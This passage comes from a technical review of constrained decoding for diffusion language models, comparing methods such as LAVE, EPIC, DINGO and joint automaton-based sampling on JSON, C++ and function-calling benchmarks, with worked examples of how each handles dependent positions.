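As of October 2026, there appears to be no published test of these samplers on JSON schemas, grammars or phrase bans. The nearest result is Kim and colleagues' test of DAPD on ParallelBench, a benchmark for parallel decoding. The benchmark's puzzle tasks are 4×4 Sudokus and Latin squares, grids in which no symbol may repeat in a row or column. On these puzzles, DAPD scored 27.3 in 18.8 steps, while Fast-dLLM scored 29.6 in 22.6 steps. On tasks that ask for a sentence containing given words, DAPD scored 88.2 and Fast-dLLM scored 78.2, and DAPD again used fewer steps. The puzzle scores do not show that avoiding linked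 positions helped, although they also do not separate conflicts from wrong predictions.

### Changing the model to represent dependence

Developers can also change the model to represent some of the dependence between positions, rather than avoid filling dependent positions together. *Breaking the Factorization Barrier in Diffusion Language Models* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoDD, which takes this approach, and *Representation-based Masked Diffusion Model* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes another model that does.

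Hu and colleagues add a latent variable, a set of random numbers that carries information about the text as a whole. During training, an existing language encoder turns each text into numerical representations, and a second network converts these to follow a standard Gaussian distribution. The diffusion model learns to fill blanks using both the visible tokens and the converted representations. To generate text, the decoder draws one latent value at random and uses it in every step.

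The latent can coordinate tokens that the decoder draws separately. In the example with a digit and a decimal point, some latent values could represent "digit first" and others "point first". Once the decoder has drawn the latent, it would no longer choose the order independently at each position. Hu and colleagues report about 3.6 times the throughput of a standard masked diffusion model at the same generation quality.

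The decoder still draws tokens independently after it has drawn the latent, so any dependence the latent does not capture is still lost. Exact masks do not fix this, because they do not depend on the latent value, and a network normally gives every token at least a small probability. The string ".." may become very rare, but it can still occur.

A model that perfectly captured the dependence between positions could fill a whole batch together as well as one position at a time, but it would still sample from the distribution it learned. If that distribution gives any probability to "guaranteed returns", the model will sometimes write it. To make the phrase impossible, the decoder would have to remove every combination that contains it from the joint distribution.

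### When the rule is not in the model

Every method in this section so far measures the dependence between positions that the model has learned, but a user's rule can link positions that the model treats as independent. Suppose an order form has one blank for parcel size and another for delivery speed. The model treats the two as independent and gives "oversized" and "express" a probability of one half each, but the shipping company does not offer express delivery for oversized parcels.

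Inserting "oversized" does not change the network's prediction for the delivery speed. PUNT would therefore fill both fields together. A dependency-guided decoder with a perfect predictor would do the same if the fields pass its confidence threshold. Even with exact masks, a quarter of the orders would then break the rule. Filling the fields one at a time prevents this only if the decoder recomputes the masks after filling the first, because the network's predictions do not reflect the rule.

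A sampler may also separate positions that the schema would let it fill together, which slows generation but doesn't make the output invalid. For example, "New" and "York" depend strongly on each other, so a sampler may fill them in separate steps even when the schema accepts any text in that field.

Describing the rule in the prompt can help, because the network may give "express" a lower probability when "oversized" is in its input, but how well this works depends on the model. A decoder could also run PUNT's tests on masked predictions and recompute the exact masks after inserting the candidates. Inserting "oversized" would then rule out "express" in the other field, and the test would detect the change, but it would still miss rules like parity.

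### Selecting positions from the rule

The decoder can make violations impossible by using the constraint to choose which positions to fill together. This requires exact masks, and each batch can include only positions that pass the product-set test.

Per-position masks can enforce phrase bans if the decoder fills two positions together only when at least one position between them stays blank. A step that completes a stretch of text can then have filled only one position in it, because any two would still have a blank between them. The mask at that position already accounts for the rest of the stretch, so it blocks any token that would complete a banned phrase. This works for phrases of any length, provided that committed tokens stay in place and at least one token appears in no banned phrase, so that the remaining blanks can always be filled with it.

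If the decoder fills every second blank in each step, it can complete a block of 32 positions in six steps and a block of 256 in nine. The text would probably be poor, since the first step would fill half the block with no neighbouring words in place. The condition works better as a filter on another sampler. The sampler proposes a batch, and the decoder removes positions until the condition holds. Azangulov and colleagues note that confident positions often occur close together. The filter can therefore slow down samplers that rank by confidence. DAPD spreads its choices out more, so it should lose fewer positions.

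The positions a decoder can fill together depend on the constraint. If JSON keys must be unique, the decoder can fill one blank key per step. If a value's type depends on its key, the decoder can fill the key first. It can still fill free text in other fields in parallel if the text's length is fixed. When several rules apply to the same positions, the engineer has to test them together, because a batch may leave a valid completion under each rule but none that satisfies them all.

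This approach saves little time when almost any two blanks could be linked, as with nested brackets or fields of unknown length. Most batches then shrink to a single position, so the decoder again needs roughly one model run per token.

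## Checking proposed tokens before committing them

A decoder can also keep its large batches and test the tokens one at a time after drawing them. If the row could still become a valid output with the new token in place, the decoder commits the token. Otherwise, it rules the token out and tries another at that position. Each test accounts for the tokens already accepted from the same batch, which masks computed in advance can't do. As with left-to-right masks, a row that has a valid completion therefore always keeps one.

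The decoder reapplies the constraint after every token but updates the predictions only after each batch, which saves network runs. It also needs no masks because it tests only the tokens it draws.

### Testing a row with gaps

The hard part is deciding whether a partly filled row has a valid completion. Mündler and colleagues do it in three steps:

1. They join neighbouring committed tokens into fixed strings with gaps between them. A row with a, two blanks, b, c and another blank becomes "a", a gap, "bc" and a gap.
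2. They build a finite automaton that accepts every text with these strings in this order and anything at all in the gaps. Each string becomes a chain of states, and each gap becomes a state with a loop that reads any symbol.
3. They intersect the automaton's language with the grammar. Any text that belongs to both is a valid completion. If there is none, the decoder rejects the token.

For example, if the partial C++ program is `int [gap]() {[gap] 2;}`, the intersection contains `int main() {return 2;}`, so the program can still be completed.

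The third step works because the intersection of a context-free grammar and a finite automaton is also a context-free grammar, and a program can check whether a grammar produces any text. Grammar rules use named categories, such as "statement" or "expression". The combined grammar has a symbol for each category $A$ and each pair of automaton states $p$ and $q$. This symbol stands for the texts that fit $A$ and take the automaton from $p$ to $q$. The number of rules grows with the cube of the number of states, so Mündler and colleagues never write out the combined grammar. They search upwards from the smallest pieces and stop as soon as they find a complete output that takes the automaton from its first state to an accepting one.

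Tokens do not always match the lexemes (names, numbers and operators) that a grammar describes. A token next to a blank may be a whole lexeme or only part of one, so the automaton has to include every possible reading.

### A bracket that fails because of another

Take the balanced string of four brackets again, with "(" already at position 1 and ")" at position 4. The network proposes "(" at both position 2 and position 3. Each proposal is valid on its own, but together they produce "((()", which is not balanced. Under the grammar's three rules, a balanced string is "()", a balanced string inside a pair of brackets, or two balanced strings in a row.

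The decoder tests position 2 first. The row now has the fixed strings "((" and ")" with a gap between them, which gives the automaton

$$0 \xrightarrow{\;(\;} 1 \xrightarrow{\;(\;} 2 \xrightarrow{\;)\;} 3,$$

where state 2 also has a loop that reads either bracket. (Mündler and colleagues convert this to a deterministic automaton first, but the search is easier to follow without that step.) The search finds "()" between states 1 and 2, because "(" leads from 1 to 2 and the loop reads ")". It then puts this string inside a pair of brackets, with "(" leading from 0 to 1 and ")" from 2 to 3. That gives "(())" from the first state to the last, so the decoder accepts the token.

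With "(" at position 3 as well, the row is "((()" and has no gap, so the automaton is a single chain from state 0 to state 4. The search finds "()" between states 2 and 4 but can't extend it, because no closing bracket follows. No balanced string leads from state 0 to state 4, so the decoder rejects the "(" at position 3 and tries ")" instead, which gives "(())".

If the decoder had tested position 3 first, it would have kept the bracket there, rejected the one at position 2 and written "()()". The order of the tests therefore affects the output. Decoders usually test the highest-confidence token first.

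### Valid outputs that the model did not write

Mündler and colleagues tested the method on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models wrote C++ functions, extracted JSON from text, and described molecules in SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures. They generated up to 256 tokens per output in 32 steps, or about eight tokens per step.

After 100 rejections, the decoder stops taking proposals from the model and fills the remaining gaps using a text that the grammar allows. This takes no extra time because the search that accepted the last token already found such a text.

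The fallback accounts for much of the reported validity. Without constraints, 11.0% of DreamCoder-7B's C++ functions had correct syntax. Testing the tokens raised this to 19.0%, and the fallback raised it to 99.2%. So four in five functions had correct syntax only because the grammar search had finished them. The fallback raised the share of functions that passed their test cases only from 4.9% to 5.2%.

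Results on the other tasks were better. Before the fallback, testing raised validity by an average of 14.7 percentage points on JSON and 26.0 on SMILES, and with the fallback every model reached 100% on JSON. The share of correct answers rose by an average of 2.2 points across all tasks. The median output took 30% longer than without constraints. Individual results ranged from 19% faster to 190% slower, and the decoder had cut the faster runs short.

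An engineer who uses this method should record how often the fallback runs, because a tool call that the grammar search finished will parse but may have arbitrary arguments.

### Gaps that are too short

The intersection test treats a gap as if it could hold text of any length, although the row has a fixed number of blanks. In the bracket example, the test rejected the second "(" because position 4 was already filled. If position 4 were still blank, the row would start with "(((" and end in a gap, and the test would accept it because "((()))" is balanced. But if each token is a single bracket, one blank cannot hold three closing brackets. Every proposal for position 4 would fail, the decoder would use up its rejections, and the fallback would write six brackets where there was room for four.

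Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection in *Lookahead-Then-Verify*, using a loop in C. The intersection test accepts a row with `for (`, one blank and `)`, but a `for` statement needs two semicolons between the brackets, which normally take two tokens.

The decoder LAVE replaces the intersection test with trial completions. When the network proposes a token, LAVE takes the row up to the rightmost filled position and fills the blanks before it by sampling from the network's predictions. It does this several times and uses an ordinary parser to check whether each result could begin a valid output. LAVE accepts the token if at least one result passes.

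An accepted token then always leaves a way to fill the blanks to its left. The same isn't guaranteed for the blanks to its right, because Zhang and colleagues leave the maximum length out of their definition of a reliable constraint. LAVE would accept "(((" with one blank left, as the intersection test does.

LAVE can also reject a good token if none of its samples works. To estimate how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues took the beginnings of correct C++ programs and blanked out about a fifth of the tokens, so every row had a valid completion. Ten samples included a valid completion in 98.1% of cases with Dream-7B and 97.3% with LLaDA-8B, so the test would have wrongly rejected two or three rows in a hundred.

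This is probably an easy case, since four fifths of each program was already in place and correct. Early in a real run there are many more blanks. LAVE also fills them independently, so the tokens in a trial completion can conflict with each other. If only one sample in twenty parses, all ten samples in a set of ten will fail about 60% of the time.

LAVE tests tokens one after another. Each time it accepts one, it stores a trial completion that passed the parser. After a set number of consecutive failures, it uses the stored text to change the row so that it can continue. Zhang and colleagues report close to 100% correct syntax in nearly all their settings, across four models and five benchmarks, and describe the extra running time as negligible. In a later comparison, described below, other researchers measured a much larger slowdown.

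### Testing several tokens together

Testing tokens one at a time slows decoding most when batches are large, which is also when a diffusion model should be fastest. Jin and Han (2026) measured this in *EPIC*, using Mündler and colleagues' decoder. When DreamCoder wrote C++ in 256 steps, constrained decoding took 17% longer than unconstrained decoding. With 16 steps, and therefore larger batches, it took almost four times as long as unconstrained decoding.

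One of the three ways EPIC speeds up the tests is by storing how each stretch of text divides into lexemes, since little of the row changes between tests. For JSON, it could reuse a stored result in 84–95% of cases.

EPIC's search runs a version of Earley's parsing algorithm directly on the automaton with gaps. This also lets it skip the conversion to a deterministic automaton, which can take exponential time in the worst case. The algorithm uses the grammar to predict which pieces could come next, so it spends less time on pieces that fit nowhere.

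The third change lets the decoder commit several tokens after one test. An exact test of a batch can show that the batch is invalid, but not which tokens make it invalid, and testing every subset would take exponentially many tests. EPIC starts with a faster test. It turns the grammar into a finite automaton that accepts every valid output and some invalid ones. For brackets, the automaton checks which symbols can follow each other but doesn't track how many brackets are open. A batch that fails this test is certainly invalid, so EPIC splits it in half by confidence and tests the parts. A batch that passes must still pass the exact test before EPIC commits it.

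In the bracket example, the loose test accepts "((()" because it does not count brackets, but the exact test then rejects the pair. Half of a pair is a single token, so EPIC goes back to testing one token at a time and again ends with "(())".

At 32 steps, 88% to 97% of the batches that passed the loose test also passed the exact one, depending on the model and task. EPIC committed an average of 1.9 to 7.0 tokens per batch. DreamCoder's 16-step C++ run took 27% longer than without constraints, down from 289%. Averaged over all models, tasks and step counts, EPIC took almost the same time as unconstrained decoding, while the older decoder took 23% longer.

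Part of this speed comes from stopping early. At 32 steps, LLaDA-8B with EPIC took 64% as long to write C++ as it did without constraints. Jin and Han attribute times below 100% to early stopping, since a constrained run can end once it has a complete output, while the unconstrained sampler goes through all its steps. But the fallback also ends a run early, and about 68% of these programs were valid only because of it.

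EPIC has the same budget and fallback as Mündler and colleagues' decoder. The results for LLaDA-8B on C++ show how much the outcome depends on the budget and fallback when batches are large. All columns except the first two give percentages of programs.

| Steps | Tokens per step | Valid without constraints | Valid with EPIC, no fallback | Valid with fallback | Passed test cases, with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
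| 16 | 16 | 5.5 | 32.9 | 100.0 | 4.5 |
| 32 | 8 | 9.1 | 31.1 | 99.4 | 6.3 |
| 64 | 4 | 42.7 | 67.1 | 100.0 | 11.0 |
| 128 | 2 | 82.9 | 92.7 | 100.0 | 15.9 |
| 256 | 1 | 96.3 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 25.0 |

Validity with the fallback is almost the same in every row, while the share of working programs varies by a factor of more than five. As in Dang and Ermon's test with fewer steps, these figures don't distinguish the effects of joint conflicts from those of worse predictions.

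The fallback does sometimes correct an answer that would otherwise be wrong. When Dream-7B extracted JSON in 16 steps, the fallback raised the share of correct objects from 18.0% to 23.7%, perhaps because some of the incorrect objects lacked only their closing brackets.

### Rejections and budgets

A decoder can reject far fewer proposals by redrawing a single token instead of the whole batch. In the earlier example, ten multiple-choice answers must match their repeats, and each has four equally likely options. If the decoder draws all twenty fields and starts again whenever any pair differs, it needs about a million attempts on average. If it tests one field at a time, the first field of each pair always passes, and the decoder tries values for the second until one matches. Since it rules out each value that fails, it rejects 1.5 values per pair on average, or 15 for the whole output.

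The budget can still run out. With 50 equally likely values instead of four, the average is 24.5 rejections per pair, so a budget of 100 rejections covers about four pairs. A phrase ban needs far fewer rejections. If the decoder has accepted "guaranteed", it rejects "returns" at the next position, but almost any other token passes.

With an exact test, the decoder would always finish eventually, because at least one token passes at every position. But that token may be among the least probable in the vocabulary, and the decoder must test each proposal separately. Mündler and colleagues observed that only 0.7% of valid completions were missing from the model's first 50 proposals, so they considered 100 rejections enough. In their C++ results, runs often reach a limit anyway. The length problem is one likely reason, since retries cannot help once too few blanks remain. Jin and Han accept that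 EPIC alone cannot guarantee valid syntax within a fixed number of tokens and a time limit.

An operator can avoid this by treating an exhausted budget as an error instead of completing the text from the grammar. Every output the decoder returns is then valid and made up of tokens the model proposed, but some requests get no answer.

### Why accepting any workable token distorts the choice

A test for a valid completion gives a yes or no answer, with no information about how probable the completions are. Cao and colleagues show the effect with a two-token output that must be either "aa" or "bb". At each position the network gives "a" a probability of 0.9 and "b" 0.1. Joint inference chooses "aa" with probability

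$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.9}{0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1} \approx 0.988.$$

A decoder that tests one token at a time accepts whichever letter it draws first, because both have a valid completion. It starts with "b" 10% of the time, and the test then forces a second "b". So it writes "bb" in 10% of outputs instead of 1.2%, even though every output is valid.

Redrawing the whole pair until it is valid would remove this bias, because the accepted pairs would then have exactly the probabilities of joint inference. But large batches are rarely accepted, so an engineer has to choose between a biased method with few rejections and an unbiased one that may require a million.

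The same thing happens with a phrase ban. In the earlier example, "guaranteed" has a probability of 0.3 and "returns" has a probability of 0.4. Joint inference removes the banned pair and rescales the rest, which lowers the probability of "guaranteed" to $0.18/0.88$, or about 20%. A decoder that tests the first blank before the second still writes "guaranteed" 30% of the time, and it has to use another word whenever it would have continued with "returns". The model predicted that word before "guaranteed" was in place, so it may fit badly.

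Testing confident tokens first can reduce the bias. Suppose a label must be "cod" + "ing" or "rec" + "ords". At the first position, the network gives "cod" a probability of 0.6 and "rec" 0.4. At the second, it gives "ing" 0.05 and "ords" 0.95. Joint inference produces "records" about 93% of the time. A decoder produces it 95% of the time if it starts with the second position, where the network is more confident, but only 40% of the time if it starts with the first.

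LAVE adds its own bias. Cao and colleagues point out that its chance of accepting a token depends on both the token's probability and how easily the samples find a completion for it. LAVE therefore accepts valid tokens less often when their completions are rare. EPIC's preference for confident batches and the text from its fallback also shift its results.

LLaDA2.2 and DiffusionGemma can revise their own text, so they may write two incompatible tokens and repair them in a later step. A decoder that requires a valid completion at every step also prevents such repairs, even when they would have led to a good output.

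### A comparison on function calls

Cao and colleagues compared LAVE and EPIC with their own decoder, DConstrain, which chooses tokens jointly. They used the 2,495 function-calling cases described earlier and allowed the keys to appear in any order. The percentages below are shares of all cases, but the speeds cover only the cases that all four decoders finished (2,149 for LLaDA2.2 and 2,201 for DiffusionGemma).

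| Model | Decoder | Finished (%) | Valid (%) | Correct (%) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA2.2 | No constraint | 100.00 | 94.95 | 80.68 | 757 |
| LLaDA2.2 | LAVE | 96.99 | 96.99 | 79.24 | 316 |
| LLaDA2.2 | EPIC | 86.21 | 86.21 | 65.05 | 37 |
| LLaDA2.2 | DConstrain | 100.00 | 100.00 | 81.60 | 491 |
| DiffusionGemma | No constraint | 100.00 | 90.34 | 76.55 | 166 |
| DiffusionGemma | LAVE | 96.51 | 96.47 | 79.20 | 10 |
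| DiffusionGemma | EPIC | 88.66 | 88.18 | 74.71 | 6 |
| DiffusionGemma | DConstrain | 100.00 | 100.00 | 81.56 | 111 |

These numbers come from Cao and colleagues, who developed the winning method and also adapted and optimised the versions of LAVE and EPIC they tested. In their tests, EPIC was 20 to 26 times slower than unconstrained decoding, while Jin and Han found almost no slowdown. One reason may be that Cao and colleagues ran the models in fast serving software, where the same amount of checking takes up a larger share of the total time. It is hard to judge from outside how well their adapted version of EPIC represents the original.

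Most of the unfinished cases in the table failed during schema preparation, before any tokens could be rejected. With LLaDA2.2, LAVE prepared the schema in 97.07% of cases and finished 96.99%, so it lost almost nothing during decoding. EPIC prepared 86.41% and finished 86.21%.

Failures during decoding were more common when DiffusionGemma had to write the keys in a fixed order. Both decoders could prepare every schema in that setting, but LAVE finished only 91.06% of cases and EPIC 81.12%. With LLaDA2.2 and its shorter blocks, almost every case that started also finished. The fixed order also slowed the decoders, because it rules out more of what the model proposes. On the cases that all the compared decoders finished in each setting, EPIC committed 3.19 tokens per run of DiffusionGemma with a fixed order, compared with 7.51 with any order. This is the clearest sign in these results that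 a stricter rule lowers the acceptance rate.

The bias affected accuracy unevenly. On the shared LLaDA2.2 cases, 82.60% of LAVE's calls were correct, compared with 83.15% for DConstrain, 82.78% without constraints, and only 75.48% for EPIC. With DiffusionGemma, the three constrained decoders were within 1.4 points of each other, and all did better than unconstrained decoding. For function calls, the bias can therefore be small, and the larger practical difference is in speed.

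Checking works with rules that a finite automaton cannot express or can express only with a huge number of states. It needs to find just one valid completion, whereas joint inference must track all of them and their probabilities. The C++ grammar is one example, and the function-calling tests show the same advantage on a smaller scale. Cao and colleagues also ran an optimised version of DINGO, which relies on a finite automaton. When keys could appear in any order, it could prepare only 71.30% of the schemas for LLaDA2.2 and 85.81% for DiffusionGemma, while LAVE prepared 97.07% for both. As a result, LAVE answered more of all the cases correctly, by 19.9 points with LLaDA2.2 and 9.4 with DiffusionGemma.

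## Choosing all positions together with a finite automaton

A decoder that tests tokens one at a time keeps the output valid but distorts the choice among valid outputs, because it accepts any token that has a valid completion, however unlikely that completion is. If a finite automaton can express the rule, the decoder can choose all the positions together and weight each valid combination by its probability.

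### The distribution to draw from

Let $p(y\mid x)$ be the factorised prediction, as before, and $C(x)$ the set of valid outputs that agree with the row $x$. Joint inference draws from

$$p(y\mid x,C)=\frac{p(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}\ \text{ for } y\in C(x),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y\in C(x)}p(y\mid x),$$

and gives every other output probability zero. $Z(x)$ is the probability that independent draws at all the blanks would happen to produce a valid output. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one and leaves the ratio between any two valid outputs unchanged.

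The output with one digit and one decimal point shows the effect. For simplicity, suppose that 1 is the only digit. The network gives the decimal point a probability of 0.6 at position 1 and 0.7 at position 2, so the digit has probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3.

| Output | Valid? | Independent sampling | Joint sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| .. | no | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0 |
| 1. | yes | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | 0.61 |
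| .1 | yes | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0.39 |
| 11 | no | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 0 |

The token "." is the most probable at both positions, so a decoder that takes the top token at each writes "..". Independent sampling writes an invalid output, ".." or "11", 54% of the time. Joint sampling chooses only between the two valid outputs, whose probabilities sum to $Z=0.46$, so it writes "1." with probability $0.28/0.46\approx 0.61$ and ".1" with probability $0.18/0.46\approx 0.39$.

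Joint inference removes the invalid outputs, but its weights still come from predictions that treat the positions as independent. In the toy data from *Why Mask Diffusion Does Not Work*, discussed earlier, 90 sequences remain after excluding the ten that begin with A′ B′. Of these, 39% begin with A′ B and 38% with A B. Joint inference never produces A′ B′, but it produces A B 52% of the time and A′ B only 33%.

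For longer texts, a decoder can't add up the valid outputs one by one. Su and Zhang report that Dream-7B's vocabulary has 152,064 tokens, so ten blanks have more than $10^{51}$ combinations. An automaton shortens the calculation because all beginnings that lead to the same state have the same valid endings. The decoder can therefore store one number for each state at each position instead of one for each text.

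### Finding the most probable valid output

DINGO finds the most probable valid combination by dynamic programming, a technique that solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones. Let $\delta(r,v)$ be the state that token $v$ leads to from state $r$, and let $W_i(s)$ be the highest probability of any $i$ tokens that take the automaton from its starting state to state $s$. DINGO computes these values from left to right:

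$$W_i(s)=\max_{(r,v):\ \delta(r,v)=s} W_{i-1}(r)\,p_i(v).$$

For each state and position, it also stores the token and the previous state that gave the maximum.

An automaton for the decimal example needs three states, which record whether the text so far has no point, one point or two. Reading a digit leaves the state unchanged.

| State | Start | After position 1 | After position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
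| No point | 1 | 0.40, by "1" | 0.12, by "1" |
| One point | 0 | 0.60, by "." | 0.28, by "." after "no point" |
| Two points | 0 | 0 | 0.42, by "." |

After position 2, the state with two points has the highest value, but DINGO excludes it because no valid output passes through it. The best remaining state is "one point", with 0.28. DINGO then works backwards through the stored choices. The last token was "." and the state before it was "no point", which the automaton reached by reading "1", so the result is "1.". A decoder that filled position 1 first would have chosen ".", which has probability 0.6 there, and ended with the less probable ".1".

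DINGO can discard all but the most probable route to each state, because any later tokens multiply the probabilities of all routes into that state by the same amount and so don't change which is most probable. Suresh and colleagues prove that no valid combination for the block has a higher probability than the one DINGO returns.

In most denoising steps, some positions stay blank. DINGO takes the list of these positions as given and assigns the blank symbol a probability of one at each. From any state, a blank can lead to every state that some token leads to. DINGO therefore checks that some token can fill the blank, but ignores the probability the network assigns to that token.

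The order in which the decoder commits positions can change the result. Suppose it commits position 1 of the decimal example and leaves position 2 blank. Both possible first tokens have a valid continuation, so DINGO commits the decimal point, and the next step has to complete it as ".1". If the decoder commits position 2 first, it writes "1." instead.

When the output has several blocks, the search in each block starts from the state in which the previous block ended. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that making the best choice for each block may not produce the best whole output.

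For a block of $d$ tokens, $|Q|$ states and a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, the cost is proportional to

$$d\,|Q|\,(|Q|+|V|).$$

With 128 positions, 400 states and Dream's vocabulary, this is about 8 billion elementary operations per step, nearly all from the vocabulary term. In Suresh and colleagues' tests, DINGO took at most 2.6% longer than unconstrained decoding. Its answers to their maths problems were all syntactically valid, but only 23% to 36% were correct, depending on the model. The same models got 17% to 32% right without constraints and 21% to 34% with per-position masks.

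### Sampling from the valid outputs

Dang and Ermon use the same kind of automaton to draw a random valid output with exactly the right probability. Their method makes two passes over the row. The first runs from right to left and computes, for every state $s$ and position $i$, the probability $\beta_i(s)$ that independent draws at the remaining positions would end in an accepting state. For a row of $L$ tokens, $\beta_L(s)$ is one if $s$ is accepting and zero otherwise. The earlier values follow from

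$$\beta_{i-1}(s)=\sum_v p_i(v)\,\beta_i(\delta(s,v)).$$

The second pass runs from left to right and draws the tokens. In state $s$, it picks token $v$ for position $i$ with probability proportional to $p_i(v)\,\beta_i(\delta(s,v))$. The first factor is the network's prediction, and the second is the chance, under the network's predictions, that the rest of the row takes the automaton from $\delta(s,v)$ to an accepting state.

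In the decimal example, if position 1 holds a digit, position 2 must hold the point, so $\beta_1=0.7$. If position 1 holds the point, position 2 must hold a digit, so $\beta_1=0.3$. At position 1, the digit therefore has weight $0.4\times0.7=0.28$ and the point has weight $0.6\times0.3=0.18$. The sampler picks the digit first 61% of the time, and either choice leaves only one valid token for position 2. Replacing the sum in the first pass with a maximum turns the method into a search for the most probable valid output, as in DINGO.

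The result is a complete valid proposal. The decoder commits only tokens from this proposal, so the row can still become valid, and the next step can draw another valid proposal. Unlike DINGO, the sampler uses the predictions at all the blanks, even those that stay blank after the step. In the decimal example, it would start with the digit 61% of the time even if the decoder committed only position 1.

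The sampler also accounts for the exact number of blanks. With an automaton for brackets of limited depth, the right-to-left pass gives the third "(" in "(((" probability zero when only one blank is left. The intersection test from the previous section accepted it.

### Shortening the chain of calculations

Each pass needs one small calculation per position, and each calculation depends on the one before it. Graphics processors are inefficient at this kind of sequential work. Dang and Ermon measured the slowdown with Dream-7B on 200 function-calling cases. The average time per output was 24.26 seconds without constraints and 51.92 seconds with the sampler, an overhead of 114%.

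They shortened the chain by splitting the row in half repeatedly. For eight positions, the method works as follows:

1. It computes the total probability of moving from each state to each other state over one position. It combines neighbouring results to get the same figures for two, four and eight positions.
2. It draws the final state, and then the state after position 4 given the two ends.
3. It draws the states after positions 2 and 6 at the same time, because each depends only on the states already drawn on either side of it. The states after positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 follow in the same way.
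4. It draws all eight tokens at once, each from the tokens that lead from the state before it to the state after it.

A row of 256 positions needs eight rounds of splitting instead of 256 steps, without changing the output distribution. The average time per output fell to 25.35 seconds, an overhead of 4%.

The shorter chain requires more arithmetic because the work of combining states grows with the cube of their number, compared with the square in the chain version. On the live part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, the median automaton for JSON had 385 states and the largest had 2,459, so the largest requires about 260 times as much of this work as the median. The average overhead can therefore hide a few slow schemas.

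The 4% also depends on how slow the network was. The sampler added about 1.1 seconds to an output, or 8.5 milliseconds per step if each output took the usual 128 steps. In Cao and colleagues' faster setup, LLaDA2.2 produced 757 tokens per second at roughly eight tokens per run of the network, or about 11 milliseconds per run. Adding 8.5 milliseconds would nearly double that time, although faster hardware and shorter blocks would also reduce the sampler's time.

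### Recomputing confidence under the constraint

Most decoders commit the positions where the network is most confident, but this confidence does not account for the rule. If the schema requires a quotation mark at some position and the network gives it a probability of 0.05, the position looks uncertain even though no other token is allowed.

Masks can cause the opposite error by making confidence too high. In the earlier JSON example, masking raised the confidence in "name" to 0.94 at both key slots. Under joint inference, "name" and "age" are equally likely to come first, so the correct confidence is 0.5 at each slot.

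Dang and Ermon calculate this corrected confidence with one more pass. Let $\alpha_i(s)$ be the total probability of all combinations of $i$ tokens that lead to state $s$. The probability of token $v$ at position $i$ under the constraint is then

$$p_i(v\mid x,C)=\frac{p_i(v)}{Z(x)}\sum_s \alpha_{i-1}(s)\,\beta_i(\delta(s,v)).$$

The table compares the two ways of ranking positions by the percentage of correct calls on the live leaderboard cases and on xLAM, another set of function-calling tasks. Both constrained versions choose tokens jointly and differ only in the confidence they use.

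| Model | Task | No constraint | Network's confidence | Recomputed confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B | xLAM, JSON | 74.6 | 77.5 | 76.6 |
| Dream-7B | xLAM, Python | 56.1 | 68.4 | 76.4 |
| Dream-7B | Live, JSON | 63.9 | 69.4 | 71.5 |
| Dream-7B | Live, Python | 22.4 | 61.5 | 69.7 |
| LLaDA-8B | xLAM, JSON | 67.8 | 69.1 | 69.0 |
| LLaDA-8B | xLAM, Python | 60.1 | 58.7 | 71.4 |
| LLaDA-8B | Live, JSON | 59.6 | 64.9 | 65.6 |
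| LLaDA-8B | Live, Python | 50.3 | 61.5 | 64.0 |

Recomputing the confidence made little difference for JSON, but it added 2.5 to 12.7 points for Python syntax, which the models handled worse. On LLaDA's Python calls for xLAM, joint inference with the network's own confidence did slightly worse than no constraint.

### Valid outputs and correct answers

Dang and Ermon tested the full method, with recomputed confidence, on several kinds of task. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers, first without the constraint and then with it. "Top" means the decoder took the most probable output, and "sampled" means it sampled at temperature 1.

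| Task | Dream, top | Dream, sampled | LLaDA, top | LLaDA, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live function calls, JSON | 63.9 → 71.5 | 22.3 → 69.0 | 59.6 → 65.6 | 56.6 → 63.3 |
| Live function calls, Python | 22.4 → 69.7 | 2.8 → 67.8 | 50.3 → 64.0 | 46.8 → 63.0 |
| 4×4 Sudoku | 36.4 → 92.4 | 4.7 → 91.9 | 19.8 → 79.6 | 18.7 → 77.9 |
| Countdown | 53.6 → 100 | 35.2 → 100 | 53.8 → 100 | 53.5 → 100 |
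| Database queries (Spider) | 52.7 → 53.0 | 15.5 → 52.1 | 53.2 → 53.6 | 49.8 → 53.3 |
| Maths (GSM-Symbolic) | 39.9 → 40.2 | 15.0 → 38.0 | 49.6 → 49.2 | 46.9 → 49.2 |

The constraint helped most where the unconstrained model wrote the most invalid outputs. Sampling at temperature 1 ruined Dream's JSON calls without the constraint, but lowered its score by only 2.5 points with it.

The scores on Countdown are perfect for a different reason, which is that the automaton accepts only correct answers. The task is to reach a target number by arithmetic on three given numbers, and every output the automaton accepts is a correct equation that ends in the target. Su and Zhang also tested a looser constraint that checked only the form of the expression and that each number was used once. When the most probable valid expression was taken as the answer, Dream solved 1.4% of the problems and LLaDA 1.0%,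 about what random guessing would give.

Unlike Dang and Ermon, Su and Zhang built an automaton for the full rules of 4×4 Sudoku. It needed only 502 states, because there are 288 valid grids, and it solved all 900 puzzles. But every puzzle had exactly one solution, so the rules alone were enough to find it without a language model.

When the decoder took the most probable output, enforcing the constraint raised the share of Dream's database queries that satisfied it from 72.2% to 100%. The share of correct queries rose by only 0.3 points.

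A schema can't catch some of the remaining errors on function calls, because the call matches the schema but contains a wrong value. In one case, the user asked for the weather in Yosemite National Park at Mariposa, CA. The model passed both the park's name and the town, while the reference answer had only "Mariposa, CA". In another case, the model set an air conditioner's fan to high when the reference answer was medium.

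### Conditions for the guarantee

Every finished output satisfies the automaton, whatever the network predicts, if the first row has at least one valid output of the required length, committed tokens stay in place, and the last state has to be accepting. LLaDA2.2's edits can change committed tokens, which breaks this guarantee.

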